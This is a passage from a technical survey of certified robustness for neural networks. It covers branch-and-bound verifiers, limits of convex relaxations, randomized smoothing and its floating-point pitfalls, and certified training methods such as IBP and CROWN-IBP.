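The bound h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 holds because h₁ + h₂ is a convex function of the inputs, so it cannot exceed a linear function that matches it at all four corners of the square. At the corners, both h₁ + h₂ and x₁ + 1 equal 2 where x₁ = 1 and 0 where x₁ = −1. Therefore y ≥ 1.5 − x₁ ≥ 0.5, so the exact minimum is proved without any split.

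Useful cuts are hard to find because the number of possible cuts can be exponential. GCP-CROWN (2022) takes cuts from a mixed-integer solver. BICCOS (2024) derives them from the branch-and-bound search. Once the verifier has proved the property for a combination of neuron states, it can exclude that combination elsewhere in the search.

Clipping uses inequalities that the verifier has already computed. The linear bound y ≥ 0.5 − x₁ proves the property wherever x₁ < 0.5, so only inputs with x₁ from 0.5 to 1 remain to be checked. For these inputs, both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, and the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4. The new bound is y ≥ 1.7 − 1.6x₁ ≥ 0.1, which completes the proof.

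*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea. Earlier tools computed the limits on the hidden neurons only once, at the start, because updating them for every case took too much computation. Clip-and-Verify has two faster ways to update them. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box of inputs, as in the example, and recalculates the neurons' limits from stored linear bounds. Complete clipping applies the inequalities to the individual neurons. With one inequality, it finds the exact best value of a single multiplier by sorting a list of candidate values. With several, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In the paper's comparison, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, against 2.47 seconds for a general linear-programming solver limited to ten iterations.

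Complete clipping cut the number of cases by 96% on a benchmark of stable controllers, from 142 million to 5.3 million, and by 79% on ACAS Xu. On nn4sys, a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, it cut them by 52% but took 2,846 seconds, while relaxed clipping with a better order of steps took 1,166. Fewer cases save time only if the extra work on each case is small enough. On harder problems, the extra work was worthwhile. α,β-CROWN could not prove one stability property of a simulated quadrotor within three days, but relaxed clipping proved it in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22. For a larger region of starting states, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

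Zhou, Chavez and colleagues measured how much each extension improved β-CROWN on image classifiers. The table gives the percentage of test cases proved, and its last column shows the highest percentage any verifier could reach.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN (2021) | GCP-CROWN (2022) | BICCOS (2024) | Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS (2025) | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
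| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |

On the MNIST network almost nothing remains to be gained. On CNN-B-Adv, 13.5% of the cases are still undecided after four years of improvements.

### The limit on relaxations

No relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can give a better bound than −0.5 in the two-neuron example. A convex relaxation of one ReLU must contain its whole graph from −2 to 2, so it must also contain the line segment joining the graph's endpoints. The point h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 therefore always remains feasible. Researchers call this limit the single-neuron convex barrier.

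Rewriting the network doesn't always make the bounds exact. The maximum of two numbers between 0 and 1 can be computed as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its largest value is 1, but the best single-neuron relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that no finite ReLU network for the maximum of two numbers gets exact bounds from such a relaxation.

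Constraints on several neurons fix this example, since ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ brings the bound down to 1, but they do not remove the limit in general. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives a network whose first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint (1, 1). Any convex set containing the first two points also contains the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every output the first layer can produce but 0 at (1, 1). A relaxation that handles one layer at a time therefore gives a lower bound of 0 or less, however many neurons in that layer it considers together.

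Scaling up the last layer's weights makes the error arbitrarily large. Mao and colleagues extended the result to relaxations that cover several layers at once, up to any fixed fraction of the network's depth less than one, and checked all their proofs in the proof assistant Lean. Convex relaxation alone therefore cannot give a complete verifier, but combining it with branching can. In the worst case, branching with the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases than branching with a single-neuron one, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. That relaxation takes a lot of computation, so fewer cases need not mean less time.

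### Exact solvers, zonotopes and star sets

Before branch and bound with linear bounds became standard, most complete verifiers passed the whole problem to an exact solver. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for values that satisfy a logical combination of inequalities, which includes "either z < 0 and h = 0, or z ≥ 0 and h = z" for each ReLU. General SMT solvers accept complicated logical properties but handle only a few hundred neurons, according to the survey by Li and colleagues. Reluplex scaled better by building the ReLU into the simplex method for linear programs and splitting a neuron only when it could not easily repair a violation. Its successor, Marabou, has since added a search that minimizes the total violation of all the ReLU constraints.

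Mixed-integer programming describes the same choice with a variable d that can only be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l(1 − d).

These conditions force h = z when d = 1 and h = 0 when d = 0. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, they give exactly the upper line of the linear bounds. A solver can therefore start from the linear relaxation and branch on d. According to Li and colleagues, this works for medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks trained to be easy to verify, but ordinarily trained networks remain hard to verify even on MNIST. Exact solvers are still a good choice for small networks, and they also supply the cuts for GCP-CROWN.

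A zonotope writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. Weighted sums are exact in this form. For an undecided ReLU, the method uses two parallel lines and adds a new variable for the gap between them. In the example,

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 0.5 + 0.5e₁,

where e₁ is the new variable, and h₂ has the same form. The result is −0.5 ≤ y ≤ 3.5. The lower bound equals that of the linear method, but the upper bound is worse than the 2.5 from optimized slopes, because the lower line has to be parallel to the upper one. Zonotopes are useful when a quick description of the whole set of outputs is enough.

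A star set adds linear constraints on the shared variables, so it can represent a piece of a set exactly. An exact analysis splits the set at every undecided ReLU. In the example, the two diagonals of the square split it into four triangles, and y is linear on each. Solving one linear program per triangle then determines whether the property holds.

Exact star sets work best when the network has few inputs and the set splits into a manageable number of pieces. The tool nnenum starts with zonotopes and moves to star sets as needed. In competition results collected by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, nnenum proved 139 ACAS Xu properties, one more than α,β-CROWN without clipping. On oval22, which has larger image networks, nnenum proved 3 properties and β-CROWN proved 20. The runs come from different years and machines, which could explain the small difference on ACAS Xu but not the much larger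 one on oval22.

### Sets measured by l2 distance

Bound propagation works best on l∞ boxes. For 10,000 neurons, the corners of the smallest box around an l2 ball are 100 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. A verifier that uses this box has to rule out combinations of values that no allowed input produces.

Semidefinite programming describes such sets much better. It expresses a ReLU through the conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0, and replaces the products with entries of a matrix that must satisfy a convex condition. The bounds are tight but slow to compute. Li and colleagues report several hours to a day for a network of about a thousand neurons. SDP-CROWN (2025) avoids most of this computation by deriving linear bounds from the semidefinite problem and passing them through the network as CROWN does. It encloses each layer's values in an ellipsoid aligned with the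 axes, which fits badly when the weights stretch the set much more in some directions than in others.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tilted shape that the weights produce and also optimizes the slopes of the bounds for that shape. To avoid solving a large semidefinite problem at every step, it replaces the problem's main condition with a stricter one that is quick to check. This may loosen the bound but cannot make it invalid. On one CIFAR-10 network at an l2 radius of 32/255, α-CROWN proved 0.5% of the test images robust, SDP-CROWN 9% and β-CROWN 12.5%. The new method proved 39.5%, or 49% with branch and bound. Attacks on the same network show that no method could prove more than 63.5%.

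On five networks trained without limits on their sensitivity, the gain over the best earlier method was 17 to 57.5 percentage points, and 27 to 63.5 with branch and bound. On networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant (the largest factor by which a function can stretch distances), the gain over SDP-CROWN without branching was only 2 to 11.5 points, because the simpler ellipsoids already fit well.

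### What makes a problem hard

The number of undecided ReLUs matters most, since each may need a split. A larger radius leaves more ReLUs undecided and makes each approximation worse. The gap between the upper line and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). If z ranges from −r to r, this gap is r/2, so doubling the range doubles the gap. Training also has a large effect on the number of undecided ReLUs. In figures from around 2023, Li and colleagues put the practical limit of complete verification at about 100,000 neurons for networks trained to be verifiable, and about 10,000 neurons in roughly six layers for other networks.

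Cutting the input set into smaller boxes is practical when a network has few inputs. Halving the range of every input once gives 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but 2³⁰⁷² for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. For images, verifiers therefore usually split on neurons instead. The hardness result by Froese and colleagues on the input dimension applies even to networks with two layers.

The error grows with depth because loose bounds in one layer lead to worse linear relaxations in the next. Li and colleagues found that linear relaxations alone could not prove any useful robustness for ordinary networks with more than ten layers.

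Curved functions raise a further problem because splitting their input range never makes them linear, whereas a ReLU becomes linear once a split fixes the sign of its input. For a product xy with both factors between −1 and 1, the best linear lower bounds are x + y − 1 and −x − y − 1. Both give −1 at the origin, where the product is 0. Halving the range of x reduces the largest error from 1 to 0.5, and more splits shrink it further without removing it. Transformers contain such products of computed values. On a set of vision-transformer cases, Clip-and-Verify raised the proved share from 59% to 61%, with an upper limit of 100%.

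Verifying a large network can also use up a GPU's memory. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) tests two ways to divide the work between two GPUs. One of them, tensor parallelism, splits the network's weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds. It cut peak memory on a very wide network from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. To limit communication between the GPUs, however, the method had to use interval bounds for some hidden neurons. On a six-layer network this loosened the output bounds by almost 800, so they were still valid but too loose to be useful in a proof.

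The second way, fully sharded data parallelism, stores half of each weight matrix on each GPU and assembles a layer's weights only when the calculation reaches it. The bounds were identical to those from a single GPU, and peak memory on wide networks fell by 34% to 39%. Sharding saved no memory during branch and bound. On one MNIST network, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the optimized slopes about 1.5 gigabytes, because the verifier stores separate slopes for each open case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes between GPUs.

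## Certifying predictions by adding random noise

Bound propagation has to follow a set of inputs through every layer, which limits the networks it can handle. Randomized smoothing only needs to run the network. It turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f most often gives to noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + e) = c) is largest.

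The noise e adds an independent Gaussian value with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each input number. Mathias Lecuyer's group proposed adding noise as a provable defence and used it to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) then proved the largest radius that can be certified from the votes alone.

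The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. An operator who deploys the base classifier f on its own has no guarantee, so the running system also has to add noise to copies of each input and take a vote over f's predictions.

### From votes to a radius

With the usual settings, certifying one input takes four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class, A, as the candidate.
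2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A. Reusing the first 100 would bias the count, because those votes are the reason for choosing A.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the true probability that f returns A. The standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, overstates this probability in at most a fraction α of runs, usually 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, return A with the l2 radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

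Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.975), for instance, is about 1.96, because a normal variable falls below 1.96 standard deviations with probability 0.975. With σ = 0.5, the procedure gives:

| Votes for A out of 100,000 | Lower bound p | Φ⁻¹(p) | Certified l2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,400 | 0.499 | below 0 | none (abstain) |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
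| 99,000 | 0.989 | 2.29 | 1.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81 | 1.91 |

The formula assigns all remaining probability to a single rival class. If a separate upper bound q on the strongest rival's probability is available, the radius is σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is never smaller than the radius from the simpler formula. With p = 0.45, q = 0.10 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.29, whereas the simpler procedure abstains. Most published results use the simpler procedure.

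### Why the radius holds

An attacker who changes x by a vector d also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Many different classifiers would return A with probability p around x, and the certificate has to hold for the worst of them. The move makes some noisy copies rarer and others more common, and those furthest from x on the side opposite to d become rarer by the largest factor. The worst classifier therefore returns A on that side and the rival on the other, with a flat boundary perpendicular to d. After the move, its probability of returning A is

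Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |d|/σ),

where |d| is the l2 length of d. In the case with 99,000 votes, a change of length 0.5 lowers this to Φ(1.29), or 90%, and a change of length 1.0 lowers it to Φ(0.29), or 61%. It reaches one half when |d| = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius.

The argument depends only on the network's votes, not on its depth, activation functions or training method. Cullen and colleagues point out that smoothing works with almost any architecture. R is also the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the votes alone, because for any longer change, some classifier with the same votes would switch to the rival. A real network may be robust well beyond R, but proving that would require more information than the votes provide.

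The guarantee requires that the output of the program that computes f not depend on earlier calls. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give the example of a program that returns one class for its first million calls and another class afterwards. Sampling would certify the first class, but the program would later return the second.

### The cap set by sampling

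A classifier that returns A for every possible input is robust at any radius, but 100,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.5 still certify only 1.91. The votes cannot exclude a small chance that f returns another class. The best lower bound after n unanimous votes is α^(1/n), so the largest possible radius is

σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The largest radius that can be certified grows very slowly with the number of votes, n. At σ = 0.5 it is 1.60 for 10,000 votes, 1.91 for 100,000 and 2.17 for a million, so each tenfold increase in votes adds about 0.3 or less. This cap causes the sudden drop to zero in published curves of certified accuracy. It can also be used to check published tables quickly. For example, Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.5 as the best noise level for radius 2.0 with 100,000 samples, which cannot be right because the cap there is 1.91.

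*LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on deterministic certificates, objects that even an error probability α of 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute, and that lowering α takes many more samples. Whether the first objection applies depends on the application. The second is weaker than it sounds, because the number of unanimous votes needed to certify a given radius grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Lowering α from 0.001 to 0.00001 takes 67% more samples or, if the number of samples stays at 100,000, reduces the largest certifiable radius only from 1.91 to 1.84.

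### Cost per prediction

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples, and 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image. At the ImageNet rate, certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours, as *RRISE* (2026) reports. The samples are independent, so several GPUs can process them in parallel.

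Ordinary prediction needs far fewer samples than certification does, because the system only has to find the winning class, not measure its lead. With 100 noisy copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the system abstained on 12% of ImageNet images because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker may try to cause an abstention instead of a wrong class. The prediction vote also has its own error probability, which adds to the certificate's. If both are 0.1%, the chance that the system returns a wrong class for a given altered input inside a certified radius is at most 0.2%.

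Two works from 2026 try to avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* trains an estimator to infer the radius for new inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* calculates how noise passes through a locally linearized version of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. It reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 76% or more at an l1 radius of 3.0 (l1 distance is the sum of all pixel changes), while the best earlier method in its comparison reached 29%. These figures shouldn't be ranked alongside sampled ones, because a linearized network only approximates the real one. Without a proved limit on the approximation error, the method estimates the radius without certifying it.

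### Denoising before classifying

Ordinary classifiers often misclassify noisy images, which splits the vote and leaves a small certified radius or none. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on noisy images. In 2020, Hadi Salman's group instead put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The guarantee still holds because the proof treats the denoiser and the classifier together as f. A poor denoiser leads to more wrong votes, which can shrink the radius but cannot make a certificate false.

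Salman's group trained special denoisers and certified 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced these denoisers with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths, and reached 71.1% without further training. Diffusion models multiply an image's pixel values by √a and add noise of variance 1 − a. This matches smoothing noise when σ² = (1 − a)/a, so σ = 0.5 corresponds to a = 0.8. These models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so a radius on their scale has to be halved for images with values from 0 to 1.

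A diffusion model generates an image in hundreds of small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each one. Carlini and colleagues run the model once and use its first estimate of the clean image. This estimate is blurry but mostly faithful, while the full process adds sharp details that can belong to another class. A more advanced sampler that adds no fresh noise did better than a single step. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needs 35 runs of the diffusion model for every noisy copy.

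Training on many noise levels explains much of diffusion models' advantage over specialized denoisers. At σ = 0.5, a CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labeled 72.3% of images denoised by a standard diffusion model, compared with 60.1% when the denoiser was trained only for that noise level.

The denoiser does not remove the noise perfectly. If it estimates the added noise as ê instead of e, with both scaled to standard deviation 1, its output is x + σ(e − ê), and the classifier may not have been trained on such images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) searches for noise that leads to especially confusing outputs and fine-tunes the classifier on them. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) removes the separate denoiser and trains one network to represent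 an image in the same way at neighbouring noise levels, so that a single pass both handles the noise and classifies the image. With 10,000 samples, the smaller version of this model certified an ImageNet image in 6 seconds. The method of Carlini and colleagues took almost 4 minutes on the same GPU, and DensePure, which uses several denoising steps and a further vote, took 52 minutes.

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses the diffusion model itself as the classifier. This method is among the most computationally demanding, with at least 100 million network evaluations reported per CIFAR-10 image.

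### Choosing the noise level

More noise allows larger radii but destroys information the classifier needs. Carlini and colleagues report these accuracies for ImageNet, in percent, with 10,000 samples per image. Without noise, the same classifier is 88.6% accurate.

| σ | Unaltered images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
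| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 |

The zeros come from the cap, which is 0.80 for σ = 0.25 and 1.60 for σ = 0.5. An engineer should choose the smallest σ whose cap is well above the radius the application requires. At radius 1.5, σ = 0.5 certifies an image only if the vote is nearly unanimous, but it still does better than σ = 1.0.

If σ is chosen separately for each image, the proof can fail, because it compares two noise distributions of the same width and an attacker's small change may also change σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this with two certificates. A first smoothed classifier chooses σ and certifies a radius within which that choice stays the same. A second uses that σ to classify the image and certifies a radius within which the class stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and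 the error probabilities add up. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

Sun and colleagues, who choose σ for each image, beat the best earlier method of this kind at most radii, but in their own ImageNet results a fixed σ did better at radii from 0.5 to 2.0. A fixed σ of 0.5 certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% of images at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, compared with 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6% for the per-image choice. At radius 2.0, a fixed σ of 1.0 certified 24.0%, compared with 17.0% for the per-image choice. If the required radius is known, a fixed σ is simpler and usually better. Choosing σ per image makes sense mainly for a system that needs some large radii without losing too much accuracy at small ones.

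### Results since 2019

The table shows certified accuracy in percent, with the best σ for each radius. All the radii are l2.

| Work | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 | ImageNet images tested | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 49 | 37 | 19 | 500 | 43 | 22 |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 1,000 | 65.5 | 35.5 |
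| Lei and colleagues (2025) | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 500 | 61.4 | 39.2 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 74 | 64 | 40 | 100 | 62.8 | 46.6 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues have the highest ImageNet figures here, but they tested on only 100 images, which gives a sampling error of about nine percentage points either way. Their three-point lead over Carlini and colleagues at radius 0.5 means little. Results also depend heavily on the base classifier. When Lei and colleagues reran the 2022 method with a smaller classifier, it certified 61.0% at radius 0.5 instead of 71.1%. Progress is clearer at larger radii, with certified accuracy at radius 2.0 roughly doubling since 2019.

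These radii are still small. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a change of l2 length 1.0 could alter one pixel value by 255 brightness steps, 100 values by about 25, or 1,000 of an ImageNet image's 150,528 values by 8. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) concludes that smoothing can certify only against small attacks and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### Why Gaussian noise suits l2 but not l∞

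An l2 radius of R converts to an l∞ radius of only R/√n, where n is the number of input dimensions, so the l∞ guarantee is weak for large images. For Gaussian smoothing, no better analysis of the same votes can certify a larger l∞ radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that the set of changes the votes can certify is exactly the l2 ball, and the largest l∞ cube inside that ball has radius R/√n.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier with a per-image σ reached 8.8% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.75, which is about the radius needed to cover every perturbation within an l∞ radius of 8/255. By comparison, Konstantin Kaulen's network for that l∞ radius reached 35.5%. On ImageNet, covering the same l∞ radius requires an l2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image received the same label, σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

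Image size is less of a problem for l2 radii. Averaging 4 × 4 pixel blocks turns a 224 × 224 image into a 56 × 56 one and cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter. The larger image can therefore tolerate noise with about four times the standard deviation σ before its content disappears, and the certified radius grows with σ.

### Patches, discrete inputs and edits

Smoothing also works with other kinds of noise. For l1 distance, Laplace or uniform noise replaces Gaussian noise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that smoothing gives a certificate whenever one can bound how much a change to the input alters the distribution of the noisy copies. The paper uses this to certify predictions against an attacker who flips labels in the training data.

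For discrete inputs, such as words or categories, a defender can hide items at random. Suppose each item is hidden independently with probability 0.9, and an attacker changes three. All three are hidden with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and the classifier then receives the same input as it would have without the attack. The attack can lower the winning class's probability by at most 27.1 percentage points. A class with a proved probability of 80% keeps at least 52.9%, which is more than half, so it still wins.

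Deleting items and closing the gaps works against insertions, unlike replacing items with a blank, where one extra word shifts the position of every later word. The shortened sequence doesn't preserve the original positions, so the same calculation covers any three insertions, deletions or substitutions. Edit distance counts these edits and suits text and program files better than l2 does. Some defences for language-model prompts also vote over randomly altered copies.

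A patch attack replaces a small region of an image with anything the attacker chooses, as a sticker on a road sign would. To defend against it, the classifier can vote on narrow vertical bands of the image instead of noisy copies. An image 32 pixels wide has 32 bands of four columns, counting those that wrap around the edge. A patch five pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them. If 25 bands vote for the right class and 7 for a rival, switching eight votes to the rival leaves 17 against 15, so the prediction doesn't change. This certificate is deterministic because the vote uses every band rather than a random sample.

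### Faulty randomness and rounding

The proof assumes perfect Gaussian noise, but programs use pseudorandom number generators, which calculate numbers that only look random. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked PCG64, the default generator of the Python library NumPy. To produce a Gaussian value, NumPy takes 64 random bits and uses eight to choose a slice of the bell curve, one for the sign, and the rest for the position within the slice. Changing one bit in every 64 distorted the noise enough to misstate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the standard tests of NIST, the US standards institute, with their default settings.

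Dahiya and colleagues call for stricter test standards for machine learning. In the meantime, an engineer can use a random number generator from a trusted source and test the Gaussian values themselves, since tests of the underlying bits can miss a distorted distribution. The seed, which determines the whole sequence, should be secret in operation, because an attacker who knows it can look for an input on which that particular noise produces the wrong majority vote.

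Rounding can break the guarantee even with a perfect random number generator. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that takes a single number x and returns class 1 if the computed value of (x − a) + a equals x, with a = 210/255. In exact arithmetic, the two are always equal. In floating-point arithmetic, they are equal for practically every number produced by adding noise to a, but for only about 46% of those produced by adding noise to 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the standard procedure certifies class 1 within a radius of 1.9 around a, even though 0 is only 0.82 away and gets the other class.

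The proof requires the noise distributions around two nearby inputs to overlap, but rounding can separate them almost completely because a computer can reach only certain values by adding noise to a given pixel. Voráček and Hein found that, for most pixel values, a change of at most two brightness steps brings the chance that a noisy value could have come from either version below 99%. Across half of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 numbers, the chance that every noisy value could have come from either version falls below one in a million. A classifier can use this to recognize which image the noise was added to.

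They used this to build a classifier with 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at radius 3, although each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest supplier who knew an assessor's test images could combine such a classifier with an ordinary one and present false certificates. For the ordinary classifiers they tested, the sound and unsound procedures gave very similar results, so accidental errors of this kind may be rare.

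Voráček and Hein also published a sound version of smoothing for inputs whose values come from a fixed set, such as 8-bit images. It assumes only a source of fair coin flips and takes essentially no extra time. An assessor who receives smoothing certificates from a supplier should ask for this version and rerun the sampling on images the supplier has not seen.

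## Training networks that can be certified

Verifiers can prove little about a network that was not trained for certification. An ordinarily trained network is vulnerable to adversarial attacks, so the robustness property is false on most images. Adversarial training removes much of that weakness, but verifiers still fail on the resulting networks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained CNN-7, the seven-layer convolutional network that most of this research uses, on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10. At an l∞ radius of 2/255, the network correctly classified 73.26% of the test images under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. A branch-and-bound verifier with 600 seconds per image proved robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500 images at that radius, and for none at 8/255.

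One obstacle is the number of ReLUs that can switch state. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), whose library and benchmark *CTBENCH* compares training methods under equal conditions, estimated this number by running 50 noisy copies of each MNIST image through a network. At radius 0.1, a network trained on interval bounds had about a third as many switching ReLUs as a strong adversarially trained one.

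Weights that cancel are another obstacle. If h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = h₁ − h₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1, then x₁ cancels and y = 2x₂ lies between −2 and 2, but interval bounds give −4 to 4. Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the true width to the interval-bound width, here 0.5, propagation tightness. A network whose weights never cancel has a tightness of 1, but it can represent far fewer functions. Certified training moves a network part of the way towards a tightness of 1.

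### The worst-case loss

Training normally minimizes a loss that is small when the correct class wins by a wide margin. With mᵢ as the margin over wrong class i, the usual loss is

log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)).

For robustness, the loss should use the worst altered image in the perturbation set. Finding that image is as hard as exact verification, so training methods approximate it from one side or the other. An attack finds a bad image, which gives a loss no higher than the true worst case. Interval bounds give margins that no altered image can fall below, and so a loss at least as high as the true one. For an invented image with a single rival class:

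| Source of the margin | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| Strongest attack found | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| True worst case | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| Interval bounds | −2.0 | 2.13 |

Adversarial training minimizes the loss in the second row, and interval bound propagation (IBP) training minimizes the loss in the last row. If that loss falls below log 2, or about 0.69, the interval margin is positive, which is enough to certify the image.

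Interval training fails if it starts at the full radius. A layer in which each neuron's weights add up to 3 in absolute value can triple the width of the intervals, so six such layers can multiply it by 729. Sven Gowal's group, who introduced the method in 2018, therefore raised the radius from zero over hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data) while shifting emphasis from the ordinary loss to the interval loss. In 2021 Zhouxing Shi's group shortened this phase by using batch normalization (which rescales each layer's values), an extra penalty, and starting weights that keep the intervals from growing. De Palma's 160-epoch schedule for a radius of 2/255 begins with one epoch on unaltered images, then raises the radius over the next 80.

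Many later papers dropped the gradual shift from ordinary to interval loss. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026) restored it and searched 300 settings per method and benchmark. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, plain interval training reached 71.40% standard and 55.54% certified accuracy, compared with 66.84% and 52.85% from Shi's group. The best settings kept more weight on the ordinary loss than earlier work had. Training at a somewhat larger radius than the one to be certified also helped on some benchmarks.

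CROWN-IBP, from 2019, tightens the bounds used in the training loss. It computes interval bounds for the hidden neurons, then propagates linear bounds backward once from the output. In the earlier two-neuron example of bound propagation, this raises the lower bound from −1.5 to −0.5. A later refinement bounds the loss itself rather than each class's margin, so the computation no longer grows with the number of classes.

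### Why looser bounds can train better

Methods that use tighter linear relaxations throughout training have consistently done worse than interval training, although one would expect tighter bounds to give better networks.

Part of the explanation is that tighter bounds can make the loss jump. For an undecided ReLU, whose input ranges from l to u, CROWN usually uses a lower line of slope 1 if u exceeds −l and slope 0 otherwise. Suppose l = −2 and a training step moves u from 1.99 to 2.01. The lower bound on the ReLU's output drops from 0 to −2, although the network has hardly changed. The interval bounds only move from [0, 1.99] to [0, 2.01]. Gradient descent takes small steps and works poorly with such jumps in the loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) traces this explanation to Nikola Jovanović's group and adds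 a second, that interval training changes the weights until intervals are nearly exact for that network, which training on other relaxations does not do.

Looseness alone doesn't make a relaxation better for training, though. After Kaulen and colleagues tuned it, CROWN-IBP reached 76.78% standard and 59.86% certified accuracy at 2/255, well above plain interval training on both. At 8/255 the linear bounds helped only early in training, and the best settings replaced them almost entirely with intervals by the end. Other researchers have smoothed the loss to make tight relaxations trainable, but Mao and colleagues still found intervals most effective.

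### SABR, MTL-IBP and teachers

The interval loss overestimates the worst-case loss and the adversarial loss underestimates it, so the strongest current methods combine them. SABR first runs an attack, then computes interval bounds only on a smaller box inside the perturbation set, around the image the attack found. De Palma used boxes with 70% of the full radius for perturbations of 8/255, but only 1% for 2/255.

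MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

(1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · interval loss.

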